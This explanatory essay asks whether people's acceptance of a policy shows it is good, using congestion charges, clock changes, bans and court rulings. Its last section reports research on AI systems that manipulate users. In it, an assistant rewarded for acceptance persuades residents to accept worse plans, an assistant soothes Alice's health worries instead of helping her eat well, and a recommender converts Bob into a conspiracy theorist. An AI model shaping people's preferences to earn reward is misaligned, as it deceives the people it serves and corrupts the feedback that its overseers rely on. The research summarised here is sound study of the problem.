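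Eliasson accepts that costs may have turned out smaller than people feared, but doubts that this explains such a large rise in support among people who never expected to pay. The first-year results in each city are some evidence for his view. Traffic fell by about 20% in Stockholm and 12% in Gothenburg, but support rose by similar amounts, 19 and 17 points. If people had mainly been responding to clearer roads, we would expect a larger rise in Stockholm.

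To find out how experience changes support for a toll, Janusch, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability of congestion pricing*, had 192 students try either a better or a worse version of one in a laboratory, in an experiment later published as *Learning to accept welfare‑enhancing policies* (2020). Students played in groups of six and repeatedly chose between two routes:

- Route A took 4 minutes plus one minute for every player who used it.
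- Route B always took 12 minutes.
- Each minute cost a player between 2 and 12 tokens, which stood for money, so some had much more reason to hurry than others.

Without a toll, it makes sense for all six players to take route A. Each then spends 10 minutes on the road, and together this costs them 420 tokens. If only the three in the greatest hurry take route A, the total falls to 339 tokens, because they save more than the others lose. A toll of 21 tokens on route A was meant to produce this result.

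The groups played ten rounds without the toll and ten with it. Players voted three times on whether a final ten rounds should have a toll: before playing, after the rounds without it and after the rounds with it. One randomly chosen vote counted, so players had a reason to vote honestly. In half the groups, players got back all the toll revenue, which in theory left everyone better off. In the other half, they got back only 40%, so some players would lose.

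Support for the toll was 56.3% in the first vote and 61.5% in the second. After players had experienced the toll, support was 80.2% where they got all the money back and 50% where they got 40% of it back. If the toll had gained support only by being in place, support should have been about the same in both versions. Instead, players responded to how the toll affected them. In the final vote, those whose costs had fallen most were more likely to vote for it, a link that was nearly absent in the first two votes.

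These percentages give a rough idea of how informative acceptance can be. Suppose we don't know which version a player had, and both are equally likely. If she votes to keep the toll, the probability that she had the more generous version rises from 50% to 62%, so one person's vote is modest but not negligible evidence. Real residents would probably learn less about how a toll affected their costs. Just before the final vote, Janusch and colleagues told each player how much her costs had changed, which no city does for its drivers.

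### When support fell

In September 2014, when Gothenburg's congestion charge had been running for more than a year and a half, most voters in a referendum wanted to abolish it. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) puts the vote at 55%, and a later presentation, *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges* (Börjesson, 2017), puts it at 57%. The city kept the charge and raised it in January 2015, and a poll in March 2016 showed declining support. If people simply came to accept whatever was in place, support should not have fallen after the charge became familiar.

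The people of Gothenburg may have been judging what the charge paid for. The largest project it funded was a rail tunnel whose expected benefits were only 45% of its costs, and support for the tunnel fell as well. We would expect this if people's acceptance of a policy depended on its quality.

Stockholm raised its peak charge from €2 to €3.50 in January 2016 and began charging on a busy bypass. Peak traffic across the original ring fell by only 5%, and support for the system declined. Börjesson suggests several reasons: the small effect on traffic, a loss of trust, spending on poor-value rail projects, and a feeling that the charge had become just another tax. But support for charging on the bypass rose from 47% in 2013 to 53% in 2016. People may therefore have come to support the bypass charge because it was in place, even though support for the system as a whole fell.

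### Would people have accepted abolition?

Never having a charge differs from losing one, as with the street that the town closed and then reopened, so Stockholm before 2006 is a poor guide to abolition. The closest evidence comes from the year when Stockholm's charge was off, and it counts against the critic. If support had depended on the charge being in force, it should have dropped back towards 34% after July 2006. Instead, the yes vote in September matched the April survey, and by March 2007 two thirds of people approved of bringing the charge back.

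Residents also saw what happened when charging stopped. Traffic rebounded at once, but it stayed 5% to 10% below its 2005 level, perhaps because some drivers had found alternatives they liked.

However, the gap in charging was a poor test of abolition, because nobody in Stockholm had spent years with the charge permanently abolished. At the time of the referendum, it had been off for only a few weeks. By March 2007, the government had already decided to bring it back, so some people may have been rationalizing its return. Others may have disliked the charge but thought politicians should respect the vote.

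London permanently removed part of its charge. The city extended the zone westwards in February 2007 and removed the extension at the turn of 2011, after a public consultation in which most respondents favoured removing the charge they already had. By contrast, Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* says that opposition to the original London charge largely disappeared once it proved effective. People choose whether to answer a consultation, though, and this one took place before the removal, so it can't show how residents felt after living without the charge.

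In New York, the governor paused the charge in June 2024, just before it was due to start, and drivers began paying in January 2025. In December 2024, Siena College found that more of the state's voters opposed the charge than supported it. In March 2025, more of the city's voters wanted to keep it than to end it, although statewide more voters wanted to end it. The questions differed, and by March the Trump administration was trying to end the charge, so some people may have been giving their opinion of Trump. New Yorkers had also not yet experienced the charge being abolished.

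The critic's claim therefore depends on how much of the support gained with a charge would disappear if the charge did. Stockholm's support rose by 34 points between 2005 and 2011. Assume that everyone with an opinion would either want an abolished charge back or accept its abolition:

| Share of the 34-point rise that abolition would undo | Would want the charge back | Would accept abolition |
|---|---|---|
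| All | 34% | 66% |
| Half | 51% | 49% |
| None | 68% | 32% |

Only the first row comes close to equal acceptance, since 68% accepted the charge. The statistical studies of Gothenburg don't show which row is right. They found that support rose when the charge was introduced, but they couldn't observe whether it would fall again if the charge were removed. In Stockholm in March 2007, 33% disapproved of bringing the charge back, which is close to the last row, although a longer absence might have moved opinion towards the first.

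The critic can fairly say that most Stockholmers would probably have been content if the city had never introduced a charge, as most people in Lyon were without one. There is much less reason to think Stockholmers would have been equally content if the city had removed it.

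## Policies that were reversed or went in opposite directions

Stockholm never abolished its charge permanently, so nobody knows how residents would have felt about losing it. Some governments have reversed a policy after people had lived with it, or replaced it with something close to its opposite. Governments are more likely to reverse policies that people dislike, so these cases are not a fair sample, but they can still test the claim that people accept whatever policy they get.

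### America's dark winter of 1974

Under a 1966 law, most of the United States set its clocks forward an hour from late April to late October. During the 1973 energy crisis, Congress extended this daylight saving time to the whole year as a trial, starting on 6 January 1974. Winter evenings became lighter, but the sun rose an hour later by the clock.

People liked the idea of year-round daylight saving time until they tried it. Gallup found 57% support shortly before the law passed. Daring Fireball (2021), quoting The Washington Post, gives higher figures from Harris and Roper, and Kennedy, writing for History.com, cites a University of Chicago survey. Hot Air (2022) reports Harris's later poll. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Daylight Saving Time Study* (1975) includes the government's own poll, which found a milder reaction.

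| Pollster | November or December 1973 | February or March 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 57% in favour | – |
| Roper | 73% in favour | 30% in favour |
| University of Chicago | 79% in favour | 42% in favour |
| Harris | 74% in favour | 19% called it a good idea, 43% a bad one |
| Department of Transportation | – | 54% positive, 38% negative |

The department's figures may look better because its table records opinions of daylight saving time, which many people like in summer. Even the 38% who disapproved had little objection to it from April to September, and most of them objected to it only from November to February.

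Congress then reversed that part of the policy. It restored standard time from 27 October 1974 to 23 February 1975 but kept daylight saving time for the other eight months, two more than before the trial. When the department polled people again in March 1975, 51% were positive and 23% negative. Disapproval had fallen by 15 points, but approval had not risen, and the share with a neutral opinion had grown from 9% to 21%. The two polls are reasonably comparable because both took place in March with the clocks forward, the first after a winter of daylight saving time and the second after a winter of standard time.

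The winters differed in other ways too. The White House's *1974/10/05 HR16102 Daylight Savings Time* (1974), a file on the bill that restored standard time, lists fuel shortages, lower speed limits and Sunday closing of petrol stations among the changes in early 1974. Some of the public's irritation with the clocks may have come from these other changes.

Fear for children also turned people against the change. National Geographic reports that vehicles killed eight students in Florida within a few weeks, but that the National Safety Council saw no notable national rise in early-morning student deaths that January. According to the White House file, more schoolchildren died between 6 and 9 a.m. in February 1974 than in the previous February, but fewer died in the early evening. The department's final study found no special hazard to children at any time of day. So people may have rejected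 the policy partly because they overestimated the danger, although children did have to walk to school in the dark.

On other measures, public opinion matched the evidence fairly well. The department estimated that daylight saving time reduced road deaths by about 0.7% in March and April and made almost no difference in January and February. People accepted it in March and April, when it seemed to help, and disliked it in January and February. We would expect this if people are more likely to accept a better policy than a worse one.

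A critic could say that one winter was too short for people to get used to the change. Russians had three.

### Russia's permanent summer and permanent winter

In 2011, President Dmitry Medvedev ended Russia's seasonal clock changes and left the country on summer time all year. Interfax's *Russians getting ever more annoyed about daylight savings abolition* (2013) reports polls by VTsIOM, a pro-Kremlin polling organisation. Approval of the decision fell from 73% in February 2011 to 44% a year later and 34% in February 2013, when Russians had lived with permanent summer time for nearly two years. Disapproval rose from 6% to 32% over the same period.

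In October 2014, Russia put its clocks back an hour and switched from permanent summer time to permanent winter time. The pollster VTsIOM had asked people several times whether they preferred summer time all year, winter time all year or changing the clocks twice a year. The 2014 poll figures are from Eremenko (2014) in The Moscow Times.

| Date | System in force | Seasonal changes | Permanent summer time | Permanent winter time |
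|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Seasonal changes | 42% | 27% | 18% |
| February 2012 | Permanent summer time | 31% | 28% | 26% |
| September 2012 | Permanent summer time | 24% | 30% | 29% |
| February 2013 | Permanent summer time | 43% | 21% | 27% |
| October 2014 | About to become, or just become, permanent winter time | 35% | 19% | 33% |

Support for permanent summer time seems to depend on the season. It was highest in September, after months of light evenings, and had fallen nine points by February. A pollster could make either system look better by asking about one in summer and the other in winter.

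TASS's *Russia returns to winter time* (2014) says that people who preferred summer time, mostly the young and residents of big cities other than Moscow and St Petersburg, had got used to waking and going to bed by it. But the share of Russians who preferred summer time fell from 27% before the change to 19% three years later. That share should have grown if most Russians had become attached to summer time in the same way.

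The critic's best reply is to count people who don't care as accepting the change. In February 2013, another 29% of Russians were indifferent to the decision to stay on summer time, which would bring acceptance to 63%. In October 2014, VTsIOM found that 39% backed the move to winter time and 40% didn't care, for a total of 79%. If everyone counted this way would really have kept the system they had, at least 42% of Russians would have accepted either one. But the 79% describes opinion around the time of the switch, when people had little or no experience of permanent winter time. Acceptance of permanent summer time, counted the same way, was 91% before it began and fell to 63% in two years.

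The 2014 change was also not the exact opposite of the 2011 one. Reversing Medvedev's decision would have restored seasonal changes, while the exact opposite would have replaced seasonal changes with permanent winter time. By 2014, Russians had also spent three years discovering what they disliked about dark mornings. Five regions did not put their clocks back, according to TASS.

Winter time soon had opponents too. Eremenko describes a protest in the Siberian city of Chita, where the regional government proposed starting work at 8 a.m. so that people could see some sun. In the Volgograd region, people voted 59% to 40% in a March 2018 referendum to move the clocks forward, according to a message on a mailing list about time zones (IANA (2018)). The region made the change that October but returned to Moscow time in December 2020, at its parliament's request. WorldTimeServer's *Russian Federation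 Council Approves Volgograd Region’s Changing of Time Zone* notes that nobody had complained about the bill to go back. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that people wanted to return, but the referendum shows that most voters still wanted to leave winter time after a few years of it.

### One clock with two names in Canada

British Columbia recently repeated America's experiment by keeping its clocks on summer time in November 2026 instead of putting them back. *How some B.C. residents feel about permanent DST amid tech issues* (Ali, 2026) reports that less than two weeks later, 55% of residents told the Angus Reid Institute that this was the right move. In 2019, 93% of the 223,000 people who answered a government survey favoured permanent summer time, but they had chosen to take part, so the difference doesn't show that support fell.

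Saskatchewan seems to supply the other half of the comparison, because it stays on standard time all year. *Time to Change* (Angus Reid Institute, March 2026) found that most Canadians wanted to stop changing the clocks but disagreed about where to leave them. Western Standard reports that 53% of Canadians preferred permanent summer time and 33% permanent standard time, while in Saskatchewan 56% preferred standard time and 41% summer time. So a small majority in each province seems to favour its own system, and the two systems sound like opposites.

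But Saskatchewan's standard time and neighbouring Alberta's new permanent summer time are the same time under different names, so clocks in the two provinces now agree all year. Alberta's minister cites this as an advantage of the policy in *B.C. reconsiders skipping time change* (Villani, 2026). People in Saskatchewan who prefer "standard time" may just like the time they already have, which Albertans call summer time. Before treating two policies as opposites, a researcher has to check what each one means in practice.

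Villani reports that British Columbia's new government is reconsidering the new arrangement, while parents in Calgary, Alberta, complain about children walking to school in the dark. Calgary police counted one fatal pedestrian collision in the first month of the new system, compared with three a year earlier, but they caution that these numbers don't establish a link with the clocks.

### Smoking in Dutch bars

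The Netherlands banned smoking in bars and restaurants in July 2008. Owners of many small bars defied the ban, and some fought it in court. By 2011, the government had exempted bars smaller than 70 square metres that had no employees. An anti-smoking group sued the state, and in 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court ended the exemption.

Smoking in these bars was therefore illegal, then legal, then illegal again. This resembles a cross-over study, but the exemption was much narrower than the ban. Larger bars had to stay smoke-free, so customers who hated smoke could drink there. Many small bars had never complied with the ban, so the exemption changed little for their regulars except the risk of a fine.

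Nagelhout and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence and predictors of smoking in "smoke-free" bars*, found that the share of Dutch smokers who smoked in bars fell from 88% to 34% after the 2008 ban. In Ireland, which had banned smoking in all pubs in 2004, the share fell from 97% to 3%. These figures measure compliance, and smokers may comply with a ban they would like to see repealed.

Ireland provides better evidence about opinion. *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places* (Fong et al., 2006) reports that support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46% among Irish smokers. This was a large rise among the people the law inconvenienced most, though more than half still did not support a total ban. Ireland never reversed the ban, so this evidence does not show whether smokers would have welcomed a reversal.

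### Abortion after the Supreme Court's reversal

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973 that the Constitution protects a right to abortion, and withdrew that right in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in June 2022. The Association for Psychological Science noted that support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe*. If people adopt whatever view the Court has just endorsed, support should have fallen after *Dobbs*.

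Public opinion did not shift much towards the new legal position after the ruling. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases was 59% in 2021, 61% in March 2022, 62% just after the ruling and 63% in April 2024. These differences are too small to show much of a rise. In the poll just after the ruling, 57% disapproved of the decision and 41% approved. In August 2022, 59% of voters in Kansas, a conservative state, rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution.

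*Roe* and *Dobbs* are nearly opposite rulings, but they did not have opposite effects on people's lives. *Roe* overrode restrictions in most states at once. *Dobbs* let each state decide, and many kept abortion legal, so a national poll mostly doesn't measure how people react to living under a ban. Pew's 2023 survey is more useful because it has results for the states that had banned abortion. In those states, more people said in 2023 than in 2019 that it should be easier to get an abortion locally. People there seem to have moved away from their state's policy.

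The rulings also came 49 years apart. Most Americans had never had the right they gained in 1973, but many of those who lost it in 2022 had always had it. By 2022 the parties had also taken opposite sides on abortion, so people could take their opinion of *Dobbs* from their party. An opponent of abortion might add that no poll includes the fetuses at stake, and that the Court was right in *Dobbs* whether or not the public accepted the decision.

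### Same-sex marriage and its bans

American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times until the Supreme Court required all of them to allow it in June 2015. *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu and colleagues, 2019) used about a million responses to an online attitude test, collected over 12 years. In states that legalised same-sex marriage before the Court's ruling, bias was already falling and fell faster after legalisation. In the other states, bias rose after the ruling. McGill University described the difficulty of establishing cause and effect from this study.

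Opinion moved in opposite directions after the same policy, depending on how it was introduced. This counts against the simple idea that people accept a law because it is in force. But the way the law was introduced may not have caused the difference, because states that waited for the Court were already more conservative. The data also came from people who chose to visit the website, and the mix of visitors may have changed over time. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin and colleagues (2016) looked for a backlash using both experiments and the Court's earlier rulings on gay rights, and did not find one.

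Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, separated what people think from what they believe others think. They questioned 1,063 people in five waves before and after the 2015 ruling. After the ruling, people thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes didn't change. But in an experiment before the ruling, reading that a favourable decision was likely had shifted both people's own attitudes and their beliefs about what others thought.

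A resident who believes her neighbours now accept the closed street may stop complaining, and may tell an interviewer she is happy with it, without having changed her mind. An anonymous survey that asks separately for her own view and what she thinks her neighbours' views are would help detect this.

Researchers have studied bans, the other half of the comparison, much less. In November 2008, 52% of California's voters approved a constitutional amendment banning same-sex marriage. By February 2013, with the ban still in effect, the Field Poll found that 61% of the state's voters approved of same-sex marriage. Voting on an amendment differs from answering a pollster, but four years under the ban hadn't produced a majority for it. Support for same-sex marriage was also rising in states without such a ban, so Californians may have been following a national trend rather than reacting to their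 own law.

### Why opinion often moves against policy

Political scientists have a general explanation for why people may turn against a policy once they have it. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which turns the heat up when a room is too cold and down when it is too warm. He found that when American defence spending rose, fewer people wanted it to rise further. He and Stuart Soroka extended the idea to other policies and countries in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010).

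The model distinguishes the amount of a policy that people want, *P\**, from the amount they have, *P*. Surveys usually ask whether the government should do more or less, which measures the difference:

R = P\* − P

Suppose residents would ideally have their street closed to cars four days a week. If it is always open, they want four more days of closure, and if the council then closes it all week, they want three fewer. A poll would show them switching from wanting more closure to wanting less, even though their ideal is still four days.

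If people's ideals stay fixed like this, they could accept two opposite changes equally for a reason the critic overlooks. Residents might tolerate anything within four days of their ideal, and so accept both a street that is always open and one that is always closed. Their equal acceptance would show that the two arrangements are about equally far from their ideal, and they could still reject something worse than either.

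The model fits part of the American experience with daylight saving time. The public wanted more than six months of it, got twelve, wanted less, and seemed fairly content with eight. But the model can't explain why most people supported twelve months beforehand, since they already knew how much they would get. They must have misjudged what they wanted, or learned something from the dark mornings.

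Other political scientists study *policy feedback*, which includes how policies build their own support. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell argues that Social Security, the American public pension, turned older people into an unusually active political group. It gave them an income to defend and a reason to follow politics, and they mobilised when politicians threatened cuts.

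Policies don't always change public opinion. In 1996, the United States imposed time limits and work requirements on cash assistance for poor families. Some reformers expected the public to become more generous towards poor people once recipients had to work. Soss and Schram (2007), in *A Public Transformed?*, found that opinion barely changed. They argue that most voters had no contact with the programme, so its design had little chance to influence them. By contrast, residents encounter a congestion charge or a closed street every day.

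The two accounts are compatible. A policy can shift people's ideals towards itself while still leaving them wanting less of it. If a fraction *c* of any change in policy carries over into people's ideals, the street example gives these results:

| How far residents' ideals follow the policy | What they want if the street is always open | What they want if it is closed all week |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (c = 0) | 4 more days of closure | 3 fewer |
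| Halfway (c = 0.5) | 2 more | 1.5 fewer |
| Completely (c = 1) | No change | No change |

The last row represents the idea that people accept anything. When researchers find that people want less of a policy after getting more of it, c must be below 1 for that policy, at least on average and over the period studied. The Russian polls suggest the same for permanent summer time. But c could be close to 1 for a policy that few people think about, or for one that, like having a child, deeply changes what they care about.

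Even if c is below 1, the critic's conclusion about evidence could still be right. Residents' ideals might stay fixed for reasons unrelated to which street is better, such as party loyalty. Neither their acceptance nor their rejection of a policy would then be evidence about which street is better.

### When people accept one policy and not the other

People can accept one change more readily than its opposite for reasons unrelated to which is better. Supporters of legal abortion might say that the polls after *Dobbs* settle the matter, because Americans accepted the right and did not accept its withdrawal, but that difference alone doesn't show which policy is better.

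One reason is that losses often weigh more than gains of the same size, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. Suppose residents judge each street plan against the old street and count every loss double. The points below are invented:

| Plan | Gains | Losses | Actual balance | Balance as residents feel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 12 | 8 | +4 | 12 − 16 = −4 |
| Widening | 4 | 1 | +3 | 4 − 2 = +2 |

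Residents reject the closure and accept the widening, although the closure does slightly more good. If they had grown up with a closed street, they would instead count the loss of its benefits double. Obamacare, the 2010 American health insurance law, shows how much the prospect of a loss can matter. Polls by KFF, a health research organisation, found that the share of people who viewed the law favourably rose from 43% in November 2016 to about 50% the following summer. The law had hardly changed, but Congress was trying to repeal it.

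Organised groups can also make one side of the comparison look stronger. Dutch bar owners knew what the smoking ban might cost them, and had associations and lawyers. Customers who would have enjoyed cleaner air had much less reason to campaign. A campaign like the bar owners' changes survey results if it persuades people, and even if it persuades nobody, politicians may mistake it for public opinion. With Social Security, the bias favours the policy, because the policy created the group that now defends it. Future taxpayers who might have preferred a different pension system have no comparable organisation.

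An existing trend can produce the same imbalance. Suppose support for same-sex marriage is rising by two points a year in every state, whatever the law. One state legalises it and another bans it, both when support is 50%. Five years later, support is 60% in both. People seem to have accepted the law in the first state and rejected the ban in the second, but neither law affected opinion.

Comparing each state with similar states that didn't change their laws would show how the laws affected opinion, but people's reasons for following the trend would still matter. Many Americans came to know openly gay friends and relatives during these years. If this taught them something about the people the bans affected, their growing opposition is evidence against the bans, even though the bans didn't cause it.

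## AI systems that can shape the acceptance they are judged by

An AI system could talk privately with every resident for a year, which a council advertising a street closure can't do. An assistant might, for example, recommend street plans to the council and then answer residents' questions about whichever plan the council adopts. If the council later surveys residents to find out whether the recommendation was good, it will be asking people whose opinions the assistant helped to form.

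### When acceptance is the target

The problem gets worse if developers train the assistant to bring about acceptance, for example by rewarding it whenever most residents are willing to keep a plan a year later. The assistant can earn that reward by recommending better plans or by persuading people to accept worse ones.

Take the earlier case of b = 0.8 and w = 0.2, in which acceptance raises the probability that a plan is the better one from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the assistant wins over three quarters of the towns that would have rejected their plan, whichever plan it is:

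- b becomes 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.95.
- w becomes 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.80.

The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.2, so acceptance raises the probability only to 54%. A rejection would still lower it to 20%, because the assistant has cut both rejection rates by the same proportion. But towns would now reject only one plan in eight, down from one in two.

The assumption that the assistant persuades people equally well in both cases is also generous. Four out of five of the original rejections concern the worse plan, so most of the extra reward would come from getting people to accept that plan. Training would therefore mainly reinforce whatever persuades people who have good reason to object.

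Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a similar problem with one person. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though at the start she would have been horrified by this outcome.

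Carroll and colleagues call this kind of target "final reward" because only the person's final preferences count. They argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles it, since people rate answers after reading them. A model can then earn better ratings by flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

### Assistants with opposite slants

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to AI assistants that favour opposite sides of a question. These experiments resemble a symmetry test because the groups differ only in which side their assistant favours.

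Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those shown favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Critical suggestions shifted opinion the other way by a similar amount (0.19 standard deviations, against 0.22 for favourable ones). Even among people who disagreed with the suggestions, only 30% noticed that they were unbalanced.

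Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans chat with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They discussed little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that conservatives tend to support, and the Lacey Act of 1900, which liberals tend to support. The table shows how each slanted model changed support for the topic, compared with the neutral one:

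| Topic usually supported by | Participants | Liberal model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | Less support | More support |
| Conservatives | Republicans | Less support | No clear difference |
| Liberals | Democrats | No clear difference | Less support |
| Liberals | Republicans | No clear difference | Less support |

The liberal model seems to have had no extra effect on the liberal topics because the neutral model had already moved both parties in that direction. So an assistant that researchers intend as neutral can be a poor substitute for having no assistant.

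Participants also divided a city budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by an average of 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. All four changes differed clearly from those made with the neutral model.

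Newer models can do the same in elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI model that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by about two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Chatbots changed people's views more on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chatbot that argued for legalisation raised support among sceptics by nearly fifteen points, and one that argued against it considerably lowered support among people who had favoured it.

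These results show that AI can push opinion in either direction, but not that people will accept anything, since a voter who moves three points towards Trump may still strongly prefer Harris. Vargiu and Nai also report larger shifts in a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed, but it also made more factual errors. If developers make a system more persuasive but less accurate, it is more likely to raise acceptance of bad plans along with good ones.

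### Whether warnings help

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether a warning protects people from slanted writing suggestions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which had 2,582 participants. In the first, an AI assistant's suggestions favoured standardised testing in education, and people who wrote with it ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

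The second experiment covered the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see whose views had changed. They warned some participants about the AI's bias before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinion. "Nothing helped," the co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The AI was slanted in only one direction on each topic, so these experiments are less like a symmetry test than the social media experiment is.

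Telling people that a message comes from AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for various policies by almost ten points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference.

A more specific warning worked better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people first read that the model was biased against their own party, agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. A warning about bias in no particular direction reduced ChatGPT's influence significantly less than the partisan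 warnings did. This may explain why Williams-Ceci's more general warnings failed, although her participants were also writing their own essays rather than arguing with a chatbot.

If a warning reduced the street assistant's success by the same 28%, acceptance would raise the probability that a plan is the better one to 59% instead of 54%, still far below the 80% without the assistant. Warnings can also make people resist good advice. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, ChatGPT argued for the view most economists hold, so the warnings helped people keep beliefs that were probably wrong.

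### Why a changed opinion is weaker than acceptance

None of these experiments enacted a change and then asked people who had lived with it whether they would keep it. Someone who says after a ten-minute chat that she would like having a street closed hasn't yet experienced the traffic the closure causes. We can't tell from these experiments whether a year of delays would undo the assistant's effect or more conversations during that year would strengthen it.

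People's opinions may also be a poor guide to what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this on 14,779 British adults, who could sign real petitions after talking to an AI model. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

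The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. An assistant could therefore raise a council's survey figures without reducing the number of people who campaign to reopen the street, or reduce campaigning without changing most residents' opinions.

### Estimating preferences without the system's influence

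To find out how much of people's acceptance a system has produced, we need to estimate what they would have thought without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to do this for the systems that choose which videos or posts to show people. Their method has five steps:

1. Describe a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*<sub>t</sub>, and each item as another list, *x*<sub>t</sub>. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to the user. The more she values an item, the likelier she is to choose it from those on offer.
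2. Train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, so that it estimates their next preferences. Real preferences are invisible, so the network learns from whether its estimates predict the next choice.
3. Before releasing a new recommender, use the network to simulate how users' preferences would change under it.
4. Run the same simulation with a recommender that picks items at random. This comparison policy stands in for having no recommender, and Carroll and colleagues call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".
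5. Score the items that users choose under the new recommender by three sets of preferences: the ones they have at the time, the ones they started with and the ones they would have had with random recommendations. Train the recommender to maximise the total.

The last step penalises influence because a recommender gains less from items that people enjoy only after it has changed their tastes. If a user values an item at 8 but would have valued it at 3 if the recommendations had been random, the gap of 5 counts against the recommender.

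Carroll and colleagues compared two recommenders that both planned ahead. One maximised only engagement, meaning how much users valued their chosen items at the time, while the other used the penalised total:

| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Engagement only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

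In a survey, users would have favoured the first recommender because they valued its items more. But they would have disliked those items if their preferences had formed under random recommendations. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and produced recommendations that users would have valued by all three standards.

Carroll and colleagues simulated the users because nobody can check estimates of a real person's preferences against the true ones. They gave these users a tendency to adopt whatever preferences were easier to satisfy, and designed the environment so that a recommender would benefit from changing preferences. The results therefore show that the method can detect and reduce such influence, but not how much real recommenders exert.

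Even in this favourable setting, the estimates were too high for the recommender that influenced users most. The figures in the table come from the simulated users' true preferences. The neural network instead estimated that users with random recommendations would have given the engagement-only system's items a score of 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. The network still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but a council that relied only on the estimate of 2.05 would have missed the problem.

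### Whose preferences should count

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues criticised judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it. Those preferences aren't necessarily better, and a tutor or therapy chatbot is useful partly because it changes people. It can also be hard to say what "without it" means, because a random recommender still shows people something, and a town without an AI assistant still has newspapers and gossip.

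Their example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe in them. If the system converted him, he would always want to see them. Like a resident who would accept either street, Bob would accept either outcome once it happened, but each version of him firmly rejects what the other wants.

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment. Showing him the first conspiracy theory scores −100, because he hates it, but each one after that scores 100. After three rounds the total is +100, so the system does better by converting him. If only his final preferences count, it does better after a single round.

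Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a flaw in each:

| Whose preferences the system serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system may gain by changing them |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| The person's at the start | It can stop people from changing their minds |
| Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on improving them |
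| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | It may allow little beyond doing nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to justify the choice |
| All those the person could come to have | It may allow only doing nothing |

Serving the person's starting preferences can also lead to misery. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it.

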